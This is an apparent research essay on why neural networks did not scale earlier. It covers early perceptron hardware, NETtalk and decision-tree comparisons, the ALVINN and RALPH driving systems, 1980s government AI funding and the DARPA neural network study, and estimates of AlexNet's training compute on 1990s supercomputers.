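Liu also suggested that a magnetic-core machine like MINOS II might have done the job in about two days. This is a better argument than the one about price because it doesn't depend on a general-purpose computer, but it still seems too optimistic. In the map-symbol test, the SRI group showed MINOS II a slide 5,625 times (75 slides, 75 times each). TD-Gammon learned from about 75 million positions, and something would have had to generate them as fast as the machine could learn from them. The cores would also have needed extra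 circuits to carry error signals backwards. Precision is probably the worst problem. The PDP-11 program stores its weights in steps of 1/65,536 so that small changes can add up. Each core in MINOS II held its weight as a voltage with what its builders called "many stable levels", but it's hard to believe there were tens of thousands.

The engineer who replied to Liu based the objection about silicon on how early computers worked. They used one small processor over and over, with most of the data on cheap tape or disk. A payroll program, for example, is tiny and reads each employee's record once every two weeks. A neural network uses every weight for each output, so all the weights have to be in fast memory or have their own hardware. The first commercial microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971, had only 2,300 transistors. The engineer also thought that even a digit reader would have saved the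 post office only a little money.

The point about memory applies mainly to bigger networks, since TD-Gammon's 16,000 weights would have fitted in the main memory of a CDC 7600. The point about usefulness is stronger. Banks found a use for digit readers in the 1990s, but by then computing was thousands of times cheaper. So demonstrations with backpropagation were possible from about 1960, and an expert-level game player was possible from about 1970 at enormous expense, but a product that paid for itself was not. The PDP-11 transformer's author goes further and says that hardware was never the bottleneck, even for language models on the Cray supercomputers of the 1980s, but a 1,216-parameter network can't support such a broad claim.

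### Could they have found it?

Researchers in the 1960s knew they lacked an efficient way to train the connections before the last layer. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of open problems, and this was the fourth. He was more pessimistic about other items, such as separating a figure from its background.

Widrow's group came closest to backpropagation. Rosenblatt's rule changed weights by a fixed amount, but Widrow and Hoff's changed them in proportion to the error, measured on the unit's total input before the threshold turned it into on or off. Their rule moves downhill on the squared error, as backpropagation does for many layers, and Olazaran notes that backpropagation's 1980s inventors developed it as a generalisation of Widrow and Hoff's rule. Replacing the sharp threshold in the hidden units with a smooth curve, and using the slope of that curve to pass the error back, would have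 been enough to get there.

Widrow kept the thresholds and looked for the hidden units that were easiest to switch. If the output was wrong, his procedure changed as few of these units as possible, and altered the output unit only if that failed. In 1962 he reported success with three hidden units and one output unit, but his group never developed the procedure into a general method.

Multilayer networks may have been delayed partly because researchers were looking for the wrong kind of result. Rosenblatt had proved that his rule for training a single layer always finds a solution if one exists, and researchers wanted the same guarantee for several layers. Minsky and Papert wrote that a "powerful convergence theorem" might still be found. Backpropagation offers no such guarantee. It reduces the network's error step by step and usually finds a good solution, but researchers needed years of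 experience to establish that. Even Hinton's group put it aside in 1981 after one disappointing test.

Another reason is that these groups built machines when they should have been writing programs. In a program, replacing a threshold with a smooth curve means changing a line or two, but at SRI it would have meant new circuits for every unit. Rosen told Olazaran that at the start they had no computer to simulate the perceptron on, so they "had to build right from scratch". SRI's first digital computer for the project arrived in June 1964, about a year and a half before the contract ended. Computers fast enough for the job existed, but ARPA had concentrated them at a few centres devoted to symbolic AI. Building machines was also partly the neural network researchers' own choice, since Rosenblatt in particular objected to the conventional computer as a model of the brain.

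It's less clear that more money for Rosenblatt would have helped. He wanted to build bigger perceptrons, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless. A few more years of computer time for Widrow's students would probably have been a better investment, and with it someone could well have found backpropagation in the late 1960s. Getting other people to care would have been harder, because the early results would have been on small problems like XOR and symmetry, while symbolic programs were already proving theorems.

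In the 1970s, computers were easier to get hold of, but hardly anyone was looking for a way to train several layers. *Perceptrons* probably discouraged the search, because many people took it as proof that neural networks as a whole were useless. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about intelligence as evidence for their own approach. By then, a student who wanted to work on a competing hypothesis would have had trouble finding a supervisor.

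## What did the networks of the late 1980s achieve, and why did they not grow?

Soon after 1986, researchers tried backpropagation on practical tasks. Two of the best-known results were NETtalk (1987), which learned to pronounce English, and ALVINN (from 1989), which learned to steer a van. Both networks worked, but they were tiny. NETtalk had about 19,000 weights, and ALVINN shrank over the years to about 4,000. They stayed small for different reasons, only one of which was slow computers.

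### NETtalk

English spelling has rules and many exceptions. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network to handle both the rules and the exceptions. It took in seven letters at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one, and then the text moved along by one letter.

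Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The outputs stood for stress and for properties of speech sounds, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. The program then chose the phoneme (basic speech sound) whose code was closest to the outputs. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesiser, to speak the phonemes, bypassing the part of it that works out pronunciation.

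The first training text was 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech. The network babbled at first, because it distinguished vowels from consonants but used the same vowel and the same consonant every time. Its speech was understandable after ten passes through the text, and after 50 it got 95% of the phonemes right. It got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child, which it had not been trained on.

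Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained networks on the 1,000 most common words in a dictionary. With 120 hidden units, the network got 98% of the phonemes right. With no hidden units it got 82%, using only about 5,300 weights, fewer than the MINOS II machine had in the 1960s. The 120-unit network then got 77% right across the whole dictionary of 20,012 words. Five training passes through the dictionary raised this to 90%, though by then the network had trained on every word.

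Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose the seven-letter window partly because they could train such a network in a few days. On a VAX, a common minicomputer, a network with 10,000 weights could learn from about two letters per second, which works out at 120,000 FLOP/s. At that speed, fifty passes through the child's speech would have taken the standard network about three days.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg could see that bigger versions of NETtalk, their network for pronouncing English text, did better. Widening its input window to 11 letters raised accuracy on the training words from 95% to 97.5%. A version with two hidden layers got 80% on the full dictionary before any training on it, compared with 77% for a version with one hidden layer and about as many weights. But they were mainly interested in how networks store information, and said they weren't aiming for perfect performance.

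### Decision trees did as well for less

Sejnowski and Rosenberg didn't compare NETtalk's accuracy with DECtalk's. DECtalk looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied hand-written rules to the rest. In a later study by Ghulum Bakiri, people judged the output of DECtalk's rules and of three systems that learned from examples, and all three did significantly better than the rules. This was evidence for machine learning but not necessarily for neural networks, because one of the three systems used decision trees.

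A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the next letter is an "e", until it reaches an answer. *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping* (Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri, 1995) trained trees and networks on the same 1,000 words from NETtalk's dictionary and tested them on 1,000 others. The networks got 80.8% of phonemes right and the trees 78.7%. For whole words, including the stress, the networks got 13.6% right and the trees 9.6%.

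Dietterich and colleagues then improved both methods by matching common groups of letters to pronunciations from the training words. The scores for whole words rose to 18.5% and 17.2%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Because the trees were also much quicker to train, the researchers recommended them for tasks of this kind.

The study's best system used decision trees with a 15-letter window and 19,003 training words, and got 93.7% of phonemes and 64.8% of whole words right. The researchers couldn't test a similar network because it would have needed too much computing, which is partly why trees had the best result at full size.

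Training also got stuck in this study, a problem Hinton calls a myth. When Dietterich and colleagues replaced the large network with 26 small ones, one for each output, several stopped improving even with only 100 training words. They tried hundreds of runs on one output without success. Each time, the network got nearly all the examples exactly right and a handful completely wrong. They called these local minima, but a flat region is a more likely explanation. With the error measure they used, the error signal is multiplied by the slope of the output unit, which is almost zero when the unit is confidently wrong, so the network gets almost no correction on its worst mistakes. The large network avoided the problem, but a researcher who tried only small ones would have had good reason to believe that training gets stuck.

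### More words or more units?

Dietterich and colleagues also varied the number of training words, to check that the network kept its lead over the trees. Their figures for the network show something else as well:

| Training words | Phonemes right in new words | Phonemes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.7% | 40.3% |
| 100 | 66.6% | 33.4% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| 400 | 77.0% | 23.0% |
| 800 | 81.0% | 19.0% |

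Each doubling of the training words removed about 17% of the errors. Going from 800 words to 18,000 takes about 4.5 doublings, so the trend predicts an error rate of 19% × 0.83^4.5, or about 8%. Sejnowski later trained a network on 18,000 words in an unpublished experiment, and it got 8% of the phonemes wrong in 2,000 new words. The match is partly luck, since his network had an 11-letter window. Still, networks with a few tens of thousands of weights already showed the same kind of smooth improvement that Kaplan and colleagues found in language models in 2020.

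Extra hidden units helped much less. Going from 40 to 160 units raised the share of letters with both phoneme and stress correct from 67.0% to 70.7%, and 180 units did slightly worse than 160. Dietterich and colleagues had expected about 80 units to be enough and were surprised that larger networks did better on new words. They also found that training for too long did little harm. Both findings point towards the later habit of building networks that seem too big for their data, but a gain of under four percentage points wouldn't have persuaded many people to try a network a hundred times larger.

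Training a 160-unit network for 30 passes through 18,000 words takes roughly 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP. This would have taken 12 weeks on the VAX and about ten days on a machine sustaining a million FLOP/s. A network with ten times the units, trained on ten times the words, would have taken nearly three years on the faster machine. If the trend held, that many words would have cut the errors to about 4%.

A hundred times as many words would be 1.8 million, more than any English dictionary contains. Someone would also have had to write out each pronunciation and match it to the spelling letter by letter. Anyone who had such a list could store it and look words up. The 20,012-word dictionary took up about 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes, and looking up a word in it always gives the right pronunciation. A network was useful only for names and other words missing from the list. The network also couldn't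 choose between the two pronunciations of "read", because the choice depends on the rest of the sentence. NETtalk had little room left to improve at its task, and the harder parts of reading aloud needed a different network.

### ALVINN learns to recover

ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van, had no shortage of labels, because every moment of human driving pairs an image of the road with a position of the steering wheel. But Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, first trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads instead. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network with 1,217 inputs (most of them from a camera and a laser range finder), 29 hidden units and 46 outputs. The network drove the van along a 400-metre path through the woods at half a metre per second. A hand-written program at the same university went twice as fast on a more powerful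 computer, but it had taken many months to develop, while ALVINN trained in half an hour.

Generating realistic road images was slow, and multi-lane roads would have needed a far more complicated generator, so Pomerleau switched to training the network while a person drove. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version with 960 inputs, one for each pixel of a 30-by-32 camera image, and only five hidden units. Its 30 outputs represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network learned to produce a hill of activity around the correct direction, and the van steered towards the middle of the hill. This made learning easier, because slightly different views of a road then required only slightly different outputs.

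Copying a good driver has a drawback. The driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the network never sees what to do after drifting to one side. Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but that would have been dangerous in traffic, and the network would have learned to swerve too unless somebody kept switching the training off. He edited the images instead:

1. The program shifts each camera image sideways by various amounts to make 14 more, showing the road as it would look from other positions. Nearby parts of the road move further than distant ones, as they would in reality.
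2. For each new image, it works out the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for.
3. The 15 images replace 15 of the 200 in a store of recent examples. Ten of those removed are the ones the network handles best, which stops a long straight stretch from filling the store. The other five are random, so that the driver's mistakes don't stay there for ever.
4. The network trains once on all 200, and the cycle repeats.

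Training required about 50 cycles, which took five minutes on a Sun workstation running at about a million FLOP/s. The whole run used about 300 million FLOP, a hundredth of what NETtalk's training used.

In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau tested what each part of the method contributed. A network trained only on the original images soon drove off the right side of the road, because its training had ended on a right-hand bend. With the shifted images, it stayed on the road but averaged 29 centimetres right of centre. Adding the store of old examples reduced that average to under 3 centimetres.

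Shifting an image leaves a gap at one edge, and the first method of filling it smeared the road markings sideways. The length of the smear showed how far the image had been shifted, so the network learned to steer by the smear, which doesn't exist on a real road. A better way of filling the gap cut the steering error by 37%.

ALVINN eventually reached 70 mph and drove over 90 miles without human intervention, according to *Defense and Civilian Applications of the ALVINN Robot Driving System*. In Moonshot's *Self-Driving Cars*, Pomerleau described a 1991 drive of about 100 miles from Pittsburgh to Lake Erie. The network mostly just steered, so he chose a Sunday morning to avoid traffic. He kept his hands hovering over the wheel.

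### Why ALVINN shrank

The first ALVINN had about 37,000 weights, the five-unit version about 5,000, and a later one with four hidden units about 4,000. Pomerleau told Moonshot that the network was so small only because bigger ones took too long to run, but that it turned out to be big enough to follow paths and highways.

The smallest network processed 15 images per second, which takes 2 × 4,000 × 15, or 120,000 FLOP/s. A network ten times bigger would have needed 1.2 million FLOP/s, roughly what the workstations in the van could do. One a hundred times bigger would have needed 12 million, which was too much for the workstations in 1991 but not for an ordinary personal computer by the end of the decade.

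A bigger network probably wouldn't have steered much better. In a separate test, the small network was almost as steady as a person, with its position varying by 7.2 centimetres compared with the person's 5.5. Its worst failures came from a lack of variety in the training images. On one dirt road it learned to steer by a ditch on the right, then swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on the left. A few minutes of training in the other direction would probably have fixed this problem, which even ten times more units would not have solved.

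One network trained on a hundred times more driving, over many kinds of road, might have been able to handle them all. Pomerleau found it more efficient to train a separate network for each type of road and combine them with simple rules. This kept training short, but each type of road required its own training session, and the system needed a way to tell which network to use.

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau planned to give ALVINN, his driving network, a second hidden layer, connections that carried hidden activity from one image to the next, and units that each looked at a small part of the image. All three ideas became important later, but ALVINN's later versions used none of them. The network could stay in a lane without memory because the current image contains nearly everything that matters for steering. Dealing with other traffic requires memory, as well as labels that can't be obtained by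 recording a driver's steering, such as which part of the image shows a pedestrian.

### RALPH and the drive across America

In July 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem set out from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles while they worked the throttle and brake. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* confirms that the van used a program called RALPH, though the earlier ALVINN sometimes gets the credit.

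The presenter of Moonshot's programme describes RALPH as an upgraded neural network. Pomerleau and Jochem (1996), in *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering*, summarise it without mentioning a network, as a vision system that samples the image, estimates how sharply the road curves and measures how far the vehicle is from the centre of its lane.

According to a first-person account on Jalopnik, Pomerleau had the idea while driving through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains and dropped ALVINN immediately. He built RALPH in four or five months, and it soon matched ALVINN on local roads. The account doesn't explain the idea, describing it as proprietary. The most likely attraction is that curvature and distance from the centre mean the same thing on every road, so nobody has to drive a sample stretch each time the road changes, which would matter a great deal on a trip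 across a continent. RALPH still had trouble with low sun and with fresh tarmac that had no lane markings, and somebody had to press a key to stop it from following exit ramps.

Hand-designed programs were competitive with driving networks from the start. By 1987, Ernst Dickmanns in Germany had a car that could drive at up to 60 mph by tracking the painted lines on the autobahn. ALVINN could handle more kinds of road, but a program written for one kind could go as fast, so the group's switch to RALPH was reasonable in 1995. It also meant that one of the best teams in the field had stopped working on driving networks just before computers got fast enough for much bigger ones. Pomerleau says that recent driving networks have tens of millions of connections.

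### Why the successes did not spread

The strongest evidence that the networks of the 1990s could be useful for more than toy problems comes from backgammon and banking. The first version of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's self-taught backgammon program, lost to three leading players by 13 points over 51 games. A later version with more training finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, over 40 games. LeCun's cheque readers were a commercial success on a national scale.

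It's harder to argue that many similar successes were possible but untried. Backgammon is an unusually convenient task because the program can generate as many games as it needs, the rules determine who won, and the dice lead to positions the program wouldn't have chosen. Chess has no dice, and a chess position can depend on one exact sequence of moves that a small network would miss. Cheques were convenient for a different reason. Banks already paid clerks to type in the amounts, so an automatic reader saved money even if it passed the doubtful cheques to a person. A network steering a van at 55 mph has no such fallback when it is uncertain about a bend.

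The inputs were also small. NETtalk took in 203 numbers, TD-Gammon about 200, and ALVINN and the digit readers about a thousand each. AlexNet took in about 150,000 for each photograph. Few valuable tasks have inputs of a thousand numbers or fewer, and for those that do, people can often design good features by hand or use a method that needs less computation, such as decision trees.

Hostile opinion was part of the reason networks did not grow. Mitchell, who interviewed Pomerleau for his podcast, told Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the conventional wisdom in the 1980s was to write driving programs by hand, and that Pomerleau ignored it. But Pomerleau's university gave him a van and a supercomputer while he was still a doctoral student, and the Navy, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency helped pay for the work. Hostile opinion therefore can't explain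 why ALVINN stayed small. It may explain more about what happened later in the 1990s, when a student who wanted to try a network a hundred times bigger could have afforded the computer but would have found few people working on anything similar.

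## Did governments in the 1980s back the wrong approach?

While small groups were training neural networks like NETtalk and ALVINN, governments were spending far more on other approaches to AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, and the American Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983, both relied mainly on symbolic AI. Neural networks got their own government programmes a few years later. These later programmes suggest that a lack of money was not the field's main problem, and they are the closest thing to an experiment on that question.

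### Japan bets on logic

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, wanted computers that could reason, so it chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given a list of parents and brothers and the rule that a parent's brother is an uncle, the computer can name everybody's uncles. The family-tree network of 1986 had to learn relations like this from examples.

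A computer can try many rules at once, so the project built parallel machines. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, there were five models, one of them with 512 processors. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. (Other dollar figures are lower, mostly because the yen roughly doubled in value during the project.)

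The machines worked, but hardly anyone wanted them. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the gains from parallelism and the use of logic for both hardware and software. He put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he expected it to be enormous eventually. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the aim was basic research and never commercial success. That is only partly convincing, because Shapiro (1992), another evaluator, had written ten years earlier that the project's goals included both original research and systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade.

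Other countries took the project as a challenge. A South Korean policy review, Hwang's *The Merits and Faults of Fifth Generation Computer Research* (1992), credits it with prompting Britain's Alvey programme and MCC, a research consortium of American companies. Alvey started in 1983, ten years after the Lighthill report, and cost about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million. The European Community followed with ESPRIT, a much broader programme in information technology.

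### Strategic Computing

The American programme was larger. Between 1983 and 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent an extra $1 billion on computing (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, drew it as a pyramid. Better chips would make better parallel computers possible, and these would run AI software that could see, hear, speak and think. The reporter Lloyd Schwartz noted at the time that the yearly budget rose from $50 million to $95 million in fiscal 1985.

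Only part of this money went to AI, and much of that went to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Managers kept changing the goals. They tried at least eight management schemes, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, and after about 1990 the programme was absorbed into a wider effort on supercomputers and networks without having produced machine intelligence.

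Neither government had a good reason to back neural networks instead in 1982, because nobody had a good way to train hidden units, and Hinton's group had just put backpropagation aside. Treleaven remarks in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" in the Fifth Generation plan would make it almost identical to the plan MITI wrote for its next programme. If Japan had based the Fifth Generation project on neural networks in 1982, it would probably have built a 512-processor machine for networks that nobody could train.

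### DARPA studies neural networks

By 1987 governments had a real choice. Nearly 2,000 people attended a neural network conference in San Diego that summer, and DARPA's call for position papers drew almost 300. Jasper Lupo, a DARPA manager, then commissioned a national study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988. Bernard Widrow, whose Stanford group had tried and failed to train multilayer networks in the 1960s, directed it. The results appeared in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989).

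The study's panels heard about 250 presentations, including one by Marvin Minsky. Many panel members were leading proponents of neural networks, so they had an interest in a favourable answer. The physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke to them shortly before he died, asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same job.

The panels measured machines and nervous systems in the same two units: how many connections each could store, and how many it could process per second. At 2 FLOP per connection, a million connections per second is 2 million FLOP/s. For the human brain they multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each to get 10¹⁴ connections. They assumed that each works about 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ connections per second. They put a fly at 10⁹ per second. The computers of the day did much less:

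| Machine | Connections stored | Connections per second |
|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| VAX minicomputer | 32 million | 100,000 |
| Sun 3 workstation | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Warp (parallel computer) | 320,000 | 10 million |
| Connection Machine CM-2 (parallel computer) | 64 million | 13 million |
| Cray X-MP (supercomputer) | 2 million | 50 million |
| MX-1/16 (experimental, projected) | 50 million | 120 million |

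A typical good machine, at 10⁷ connections per second, was therefore a hundred times slower than a fly. Spending more on existing machines wouldn't have helped much. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that supercomputers offered little more than systems costing far less, and that researchers couldn't get much more speed by combining several of the big parallel machines.

However, the comparison with animals is a poor guide to what a machine can do. Ordinary PCs reached the fly's 10⁹ connections per second in about 2000, but nobody had a program that could match a fly's abilities.

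The panels forecast that new hardware, including gallium arsenide chips, analog chips and optical devices, would reach about 10¹² connections per second within five or six years. Training AlexNet required roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would take about 800 years at 10⁷ connections per second and about three days at 10¹². If the forecast had come true and the new devices had been precise enough, the hardware to train AlexNet would have existed by 1994.

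### Was hardware really the limit?

Researchers showed the panels 77 applications. The panels looked closely at 11, of which only four were in practical use:

- a program that judged loan applications
- a monitor for a light-bulb production line
- a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words
- a device that cleaned up signals on long-distance telephone lines

All four ran on personal computers. The production-line monitor had a single layer, and the telephone device, probably the greatest commercial success of the four, consisted of a single unit.

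The panels concluded that hardware was holding back important applications. But they also found that the existing applications needed much less speed and storage than the available machines offered. They attributed this to researchers without funding, who had used cheap computers and chosen problems to fit. This is plausible, and one of the 11 applications supports it. That application, a vision network that filled in the outline of a tank hidden behind trees, had 17 million connections. It ran on a VAX, which processed 100,000 connections per second and so would have needed nearly three minutes to use each connection once.

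Most of the 11 were small, though, and wouldn't obviously have done better on a faster machine. A network that distinguished sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks had 60 inputs and 12 hidden units, and classified 90% of its 104 test echoes correctly. A vowel recogniser made as many errors as the best conventional method. The answer to Feynman's third question is not very favourable on these results, which also came from tiny sets of examples. The vowel network had about 330 spoken vowels, half of them for training.

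Even the enthusiasts expected neural networks to find a niche alongside databases and expert systems, and thought them highly unlikely to replace either. They did see that someone had to find out what happened to training as networks grew to millions of units. They ended by warning that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

### $390 million or $33 million?

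The figures people often quote, $400 million requested by the study and $33 million granted by DARPA, are about right, but comparing them is misleading. The proposal, which Lupo made public in July 1988, was for $390 million over eight years. Pennisi's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* put it that year at more than $400 million, which is probably where the round number comes from. Widrow had wanted five times as much, according to a press report that Olazaran cites.

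The $33 million was for a trial programme of 17 months according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), two years according to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, or 28 months according to Olazaran. If DARPA had spent the proposed $390 million evenly over eight years, the first 28 months would have cost $114 million, so the trial received about 29% of what its supporters wanted for that period. If the trial was 17 months long, it received nearly half. The cut was serious, but much smaller than the twelvefold one that the usual comparison implies. The trial also led to a full programme, and Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, write that the funding continued for eight years in all, the length of the original proposal.

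Lupo called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, more cautiously called the programme a gamble. Olazaran quotes him explaining the belief that, since small networks did small things on small problems, large networks would do large things on large problems. Fields added that the theory wasn't good enough to support this, so DARPA would look for evidence in experiments. A senior official with a budget therefore understood the case for scale in 1988, more than twenty years before AlexNet, but no machine available to him could test it properly.

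Neural network research had plenty of sponsors besides DARPA around 1990. By 1989 most of the major American funding agencies had neural network programmes. ESPRIT had two neural network projects, Annie and Pygmalion, and the West German government had its own programme. By December 1990 about 300 companies were selling neural network products.

### The chips

Much of this effort went into special hardware. *Neural Network Chips* (1988), a Bell Labs paper, argued that the effectiveness of neural networks largely depended on whether engineers could build them efficiently in parallel hardware. A neural chip could keep the weights beside many small multipliers and use them all at once, instead of fetching them one by one.

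Intel's ETANN, an analog chip, held 10,240 weights as electric charges and processed about 2 billion connections per second. This was 40 times the speed of the Cray in DARPA's table, but only about 1/500 of the speed the study had forecast for single chips. Training required a separate computer, so ETANN ran finished networks faster but did little to help researchers find better ones. CNAPS, a digital chip from Adaptive Solutions, was more flexible. It had 64 simple processors and could run backpropagation. Intel also made a digital chip, the Ni1000.

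Dan Hammerstrom, who founded Adaptive Solutions, writes in a note printed with Alspector and Dietterich's article that DARPA was a key investor in these chips. He says they had a short life because ordinary processors kept doubling in performance for the same price, so customers could wait. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, they catch up in five years with a special chip designed to be ten times faster than those available when its design began. If the design took three years, the chip has two years left to find customers, who must also learn to program it.

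Parallel hardware eventually succeeded in the form of graphics chips. Their advantage over the neural chips of 1990 was mostly commercial. People who played computer games paid for a new generation every year or two, whether or not anyone was training neural networks. The $33 million in funding could not create a similar market for neural chips.

### What the programmes found

Alspector and Dietterich judge the DARPA programme a success. They write that neural networks showed "clear superiority" in its tests on speech, sonar and the recognition of military targets, and that many methods now standard in machine learning date from this period. Their judgement should be treated with some caution, because Alspector sat on the hardware panel of the 1987 study and designed neural chips, and DARPA supported the article. Speech researchers also kept their older methods for another twenty years, which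 would be unlikely if neural networks had been so clearly superior.

According to the same article, the programme's theoretical work led to the support vector machine, which displaced neural networks in the late 1990s. DARPA may therefore have helped to pay for the main rival to neural networks. DARPA had asked for fair comparisons between neural networks and other methods, so this wasn't a mistake.

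Japan ran a longer programme, MITI's Real World Computing, from 1992 to 2002. Its planners hoped for $30 million to $40 million a year, which is about the total that DARPA's advisers had asked for in 1988. Neural networks were only one part of the programme. Kahaner (1992) describes a plan to combine them with massively parallel computers, optical computing and logic programming. Computerworld's *Japan RWC project offers glimpses into IT future* reports that 54 laboratories took part.

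The programme did reasonably well by ordinary standards. *Effectiveness of Japan's government sponsored research project* (2002) found that citations to its papers in the first six years compared well with the Fifth Generation's, and that taking part seemed to increase companies' patents. Its best-known product is probably SCore, software that makes a cluster of ordinary PCs work as one parallel computer. The programme produced nothing like AlexNet, though it ran during the years when Western researchers were leaving neural networks.

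This is evidence, though not very strong, that money alone would not have been enough. Neural networks shared the budget with three other technologies, and 54 laboratories with flexible goals had no particular reason to put their effort into one large network. Researchers might have learned more if the same money had gone to a single big attempt at recognising photographs, at least about how many photographs the task required.

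### What the symbolic programmes paid for

Some of the money for the "wrong" approach reached neural networks anyway. Strategic Computing supported parallel computers, and neural network researchers were among the first to use them. The study's panels heard a talk on backpropagation on the Connection Machine and another on the Warp, a parallel computer that Carnegie Mellon University had developed with DARPA's support. Pomerleau trained the first ALVINN on the Warp, and the van it drove also came out of DARPA's work on autonomous vehicles. (Defense Media Network writes that both of the teams DARPA funded in 1985 to build self-driving vehicles used neural networks. This is doubtful, because Carnegie Mellon's van was still driving with hand-written programs when ALVINN arrived.)

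DARPA also paid for TIMIT, the collection of recorded speech on which two students beat the established methods in 2009. The test already existed by the time they had the right network and a fast enough chip.

These programmes should not be credited with the revival, since games shaped the graphics chips of 2012 more than the Connection Machine did. But if the US government had moved Strategic Computing's money to neural networks in 1983, neural network researchers would have lacked some of the machines they used in 1988.

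### Would the full $390 million have helped?

The best argument for a larger programme is that it would have paid for more researchers. The grant was about $81 million less than the proposal over the first 28 months. If a doctoral student cost $50,000 a year, the difference would have paid for about 320 five-year doctorates. MIT Lincoln Laboratory counted only hundreds of people working on neural networks in the United States, so the field could have grown substantially. With more people, somebody might have tried the simpler activation function or the better starting weights a few years sooner.

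The money could also have bought data and convenient machines. The panels said researchers needed systems that were easy to use and let them try many ideas on many data sets quickly. They thought the MX-1, which combined 16 ordinary signal-processing chips, was the most useful design. This was good advice, and researchers after 2012 worked in roughly this way. But the panels' long-term hopes were for gallium arsenide, analog and optical hardware, and a bigger budget would probably have bought more of that hardware, very little of which ever became useful for training networks.

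Timing was a bigger problem. In 1989 the field had money and enthusiasm, but its computers would have needed centuries to train AlexNet. By 2000 computers were thousands of times faster, but much of the money and most of the enthusiasm had gone. Spending $390 million by 1996 would have made this mismatch worse. A programme a tenth as big that lasted until 2005 would have been better, since it could have kept a few groups working on large networks until an ordinary PC was faster than any machine in DARPA's table. No agency in 1988 had much reason to plan that way. Fields wanted to know within a couple of years whether his gamble was working, and researchers who must show results that soon choose experiments that fit the machines they already have.

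## Could the computers of the 1990s have trained a modern deep network?

At least one could have. In 1997 ASCI Red, a supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was fast enough to train AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. A good workstation of the same period would have needed about 300 years. An ordinary research group couldn't have afforded to train it until about 2007.

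### What AlexNet cost to train

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) gives the size of every layer of AlexNet, which is enough to calculate how much arithmetic the network does per image. The first layer applies 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions. Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so applying it at one position takes 363 multiplications, each followed by an addition. The first layer therefore needs 96 × 55 × 55 × 363, or about 105 million, multiply-adds. The other seven layers bring the total to about 725 million per image.

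Training takes the usual 6 FLOP per multiply-add, and the network went through 1.2 million photographs 90 times:

6 × 725 million × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) calculates the same figure this way and then checks it against the hardware. Training took five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If the chips ran at a third of their peak, together they did about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The one-third is a guess from OpenAI's experience, so the close match is partly luck, but the true figure is unlikely to be more than two or three times higher or lower.

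The rule of thumb for dense networks puts AlexNet's training compute at 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is too low by a factor of twelve because AlexNet's convolutional layers hold about 4% of its weights but account for 92% of its computation.

### The fastest computer in the world

Intel built ASCI Red under a $55 million contract. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*, its purpose was to simulate nuclear weapons so that the United States could maintain them without underground tests. It had over 9,000 Pentium Pro chips, which Intel also sold for ordinary PCs. As TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* records, it was the first computer to reach 10¹² FLOP/s, and it stayed the fastest in the world for three years. At that speed, AlexNet would have taken:

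5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP ÷ 10¹² FLOP/s = 500,000 seconds, or about six days

This is how long AlexNet's two graphics chips took in 2012, since a third of their combined peak is also about 10¹² FLOP/s.

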